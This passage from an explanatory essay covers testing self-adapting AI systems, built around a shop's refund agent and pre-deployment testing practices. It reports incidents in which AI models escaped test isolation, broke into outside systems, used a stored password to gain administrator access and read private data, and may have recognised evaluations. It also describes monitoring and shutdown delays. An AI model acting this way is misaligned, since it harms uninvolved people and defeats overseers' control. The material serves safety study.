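The confidence formula also assumes that the sampled conditions match those in use. In another experiment, Mandrioli and Maggio used 160 sports videos from YouTube to test software that adjusts how it compresses video. They then considered an engineer who tests only at resolutions above and below 1080p and assumes the results also apply to 1080p. When the software used a strategy that learns by trial and error, adding the 1080p videos increased the worst error in frame size by 40%. A confidence figure calculated without those videos would not have reflected this increase.

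The number of tests also limits how strong a claim can be. The paper states that 160 videos support a claim about 99% of future videos with 96% confidence, but its formula gives only 80% confidence.

For the refund agent, each run could simulate its first ten days as 5,000 conversations, starting with an empty memory. The score could be the share of bad refunds on the last day. To make a claim about 98% of such runs with 95% confidence, the shop needs 149 runs, or 745,000 conversations, about a twentieth of the 15 million needed for the stricter claim discussed earlier. A bad habit that develops in one run in fifty would probably appear at least once.

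The result would cover only the first ten days, and it would depend on the simulated customers rating replies as real ones do. But the shop would see some of what the agent can learn from customer ratings, which it can't see by testing the agent with an empty memory.

### Testing the feedback loop before the rest exists

Engineers can test some of the adaptation logic before building the rest of the system. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (Hänsel, Vogel and Giese, 2018) proposes testing with the run-time model, the managing system's up-to-date description of the software it controls. The analysis and planning steps read and change only this model, so a tester can write one by hand and run those steps on it.

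In a one-way test, the tester deletes a component from the model and runs the analysis, which should mark the component as missing. Planning should then restore it. The oracle is a prepared model of the correct result.

Some errors appear only after several rounds of adaptation. To find these, Hänsel and colleagues connect analysis and planning to a simulation of everything else, which keeps supplying new situations. The oracle is a rule about the whole sequence, for example that no fault may last more than three rounds. Engineers can later use the same rule to monitor the real system.

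Like the isolated tests described earlier, these tests help locate faults in the adaptation logic. The monitoring and execution steps are harder to test this way because they need real software. Hänsel and colleagues have the execution step apply a model to the software and the monitoring step read a model back from it. If the two models match, both steps probably work, although a fault in one can hide a fault in the other. The simulation may also contain errors that hide a bad adaptation or make a good one look wrong. The researchers tried the scheme only in a small case study, so there is little evidence of how many faults it finds in practice.

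The shop's agent has no separate analysis step, but the shop can still write a memory of well-rated refunds by hand and see how the agent handles the next unreasonable request. Shao and colleagues did much the same in their 40 cases. This test shows in March how the agent might respond to experience it won't have until June.

### Is testing before public release too late?

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a test just before public release can therefore come too late. It compares such tests to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which suit products that mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it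 may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

Theft is the hardest of these to reverse. A company can end internal use at once, but somebody can steal a trained model for as long as it exists. METR recommended forecasting what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also asked for better security, internal monitoring and more openness about unreleased models. It called testing before public release probably necessary but insufficient.

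An incident in July 2026 strongly supported the argument. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during an internal security test. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so a rule that required tests only before public release would not have applied to it.

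OpenAI's rules already covered part of this problem. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the highest level of dangerous capability, regardless of release plans. After the July incident, the company tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and external release. As 日本時事新聞 explains, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

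In the research stage, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments without internet access because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff then try the model in their daily work, where it can access the internet, internal messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing staff use, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model behaves. Before external release, it runs more evaluations, brings in outside testers for the most capable models and reviews the alerts from staff use.

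Staff use therefore serves as a field test for the public release and supplies new test cases. OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had acted against its developers' intentions during internal use, and found that new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes moving the first check even earlier, by requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

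In principle, these reviews address much of METR's objection. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to use the model, although a board committee oversees them, and a published procedure is not evidence that a review has ever stopped anything. Outside checks on internal use have only just begun. Wiblin (2026) describes a METR project in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, working out how a malicious Claude might run there without permission. He notes that no existing regulation is designed to measure this risk.

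Monitoring inside a company can also be slow to stop a model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run stopped only after two and a half hours. In August, Fortune (2026) had reported new procedures under which staff would pause a run if they couldn't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes. If those procedures covered this run, staff either dismissed the alert at first or missed the deadline.

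OpenAI now has a central control that can stop research models within 35 seconds of an order. This speeds up only the shutdown itself, since a person or program must still notice the problem and decide to give the order.

### When the test itself reaches the outside world

Testing before release protects outsiders only if the system can't reach them during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against hacking.

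*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the fourth case, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and could no longer complete the task. It tried to abort, but another misconfiguration made the command fail, and it tried to give up seven more times. Later it found a third party's machine and mistook it for part of the exercise. It used a password stored there to gain administrator access, then read one person's private information. The session ended only when the model reached its text limit.

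Such incidents were rare in the tests Anthropic searched. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) reports that the first three occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That search missed the fourth incident, but a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The low rate is weak evidence of restraint, because many of those runs may never have had internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access in a separate test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The models and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that the first rate was low more because of isolation than good behaviour. AISI no longer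 enables internet access by default in its security tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Finding these faults was useful, but the tests harmed people who had not agreed to take part. Well-isolated tests might have revealed the same faults without harming anyone. The isolation must also be tested, and OpenAI now has its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of its research environment.

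Some models also show signs of recognising tests, which makes test results weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed the evaluation.

### Dividing the work for the refund agent

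The shop can decide where to test for each kind of failure by asking whether it can undo the harm, how soon it would notice, and how often the relevant part of the agent changes. For failures it can undo, a rough estimate of the cost is

damage = failures per day × cost of each failure × days until the shop stops them.

In the earlier example of a doubled failure rate, the agent makes five extra mistakes a day. At $40 each, they cost the shop $1,200 if it stops them after six days, or $4,000 if it takes two weeks longer to learn which refunds were wrong. Many shops would accept that risk and rely on monitoring. Even immediate detection is too late for a leaked address, so the shop has to prevent the first leak.

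The rate of change matters because a test result is useful only if it stays valid for longer than the test takes. A two-hour test of payment code that changes four times a year easily meets this condition. A two-hour test of the agent's memory is out of date before it finishes, because the agent saves about 40 new notes while it runs. The shop must either slow the change, as with the weekly draft memory described earlier, or put fixed limits around it.

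| Possible failure | Can the shop undo it? | How soon would it notice? | How often does the relevant part change? | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals another customer's address | No | Perhaps never | Access rules: a few times a year | Attempts to get at the data, before anyone uses the agent |
| The shop pays twice for one item | Usually | At once, with a monitor | Payment code: a few times a year | Tests of the blocking code before release, then the monitor |
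| The agent learns to grant unreasonable refunds | Partly | Days or weeks | Memory: after every conversation | Simulated histories before release, then labelled samples in use |
| Replies become slow or rude | Mostly | Hours for speed, days for rudeness | Memory: after every conversation | A gradual release, then monitoring |
| A new language model behaves worse | Yes, if the old one is still available | Days | Model: whenever the provider replaces it | The full set of tests before the switch |

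METR's argument affects the first row. If the shop's employees try the agent in February with the real customer database, the agent could reveal a customer's address a month before the March tests. The shop should therefore test access to personal data before the staff trial, or run the trial with invented customers. Other tests can wait until after the trial, when employees will have found awkward requests that nobody had written down.

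The shop also needs to test its recovery system before release. It should stop the agent in the middle of a refund, restore last week's memory and check that no payment went out twice. The January incident at Anthropic shows what can happen when a stop command doesn't work. Unlike a test of the agent's judgement, this test doesn't depend much on what the agent will learn, so its result should hold until somebody changes the recovery system.

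The estimate of damage is least reliable for customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. The shop can still pay them if it finds out, but many will shop elsewhere without complaining, and refusing them saves the shop money. A monitor that tracks only costs and complaints could therefore show an improvement. Before release, the shop can test the agent with valid claims that are easy to mistake for invalid ones. After release, its staff have to check a random sample of refusals as well as refunds.
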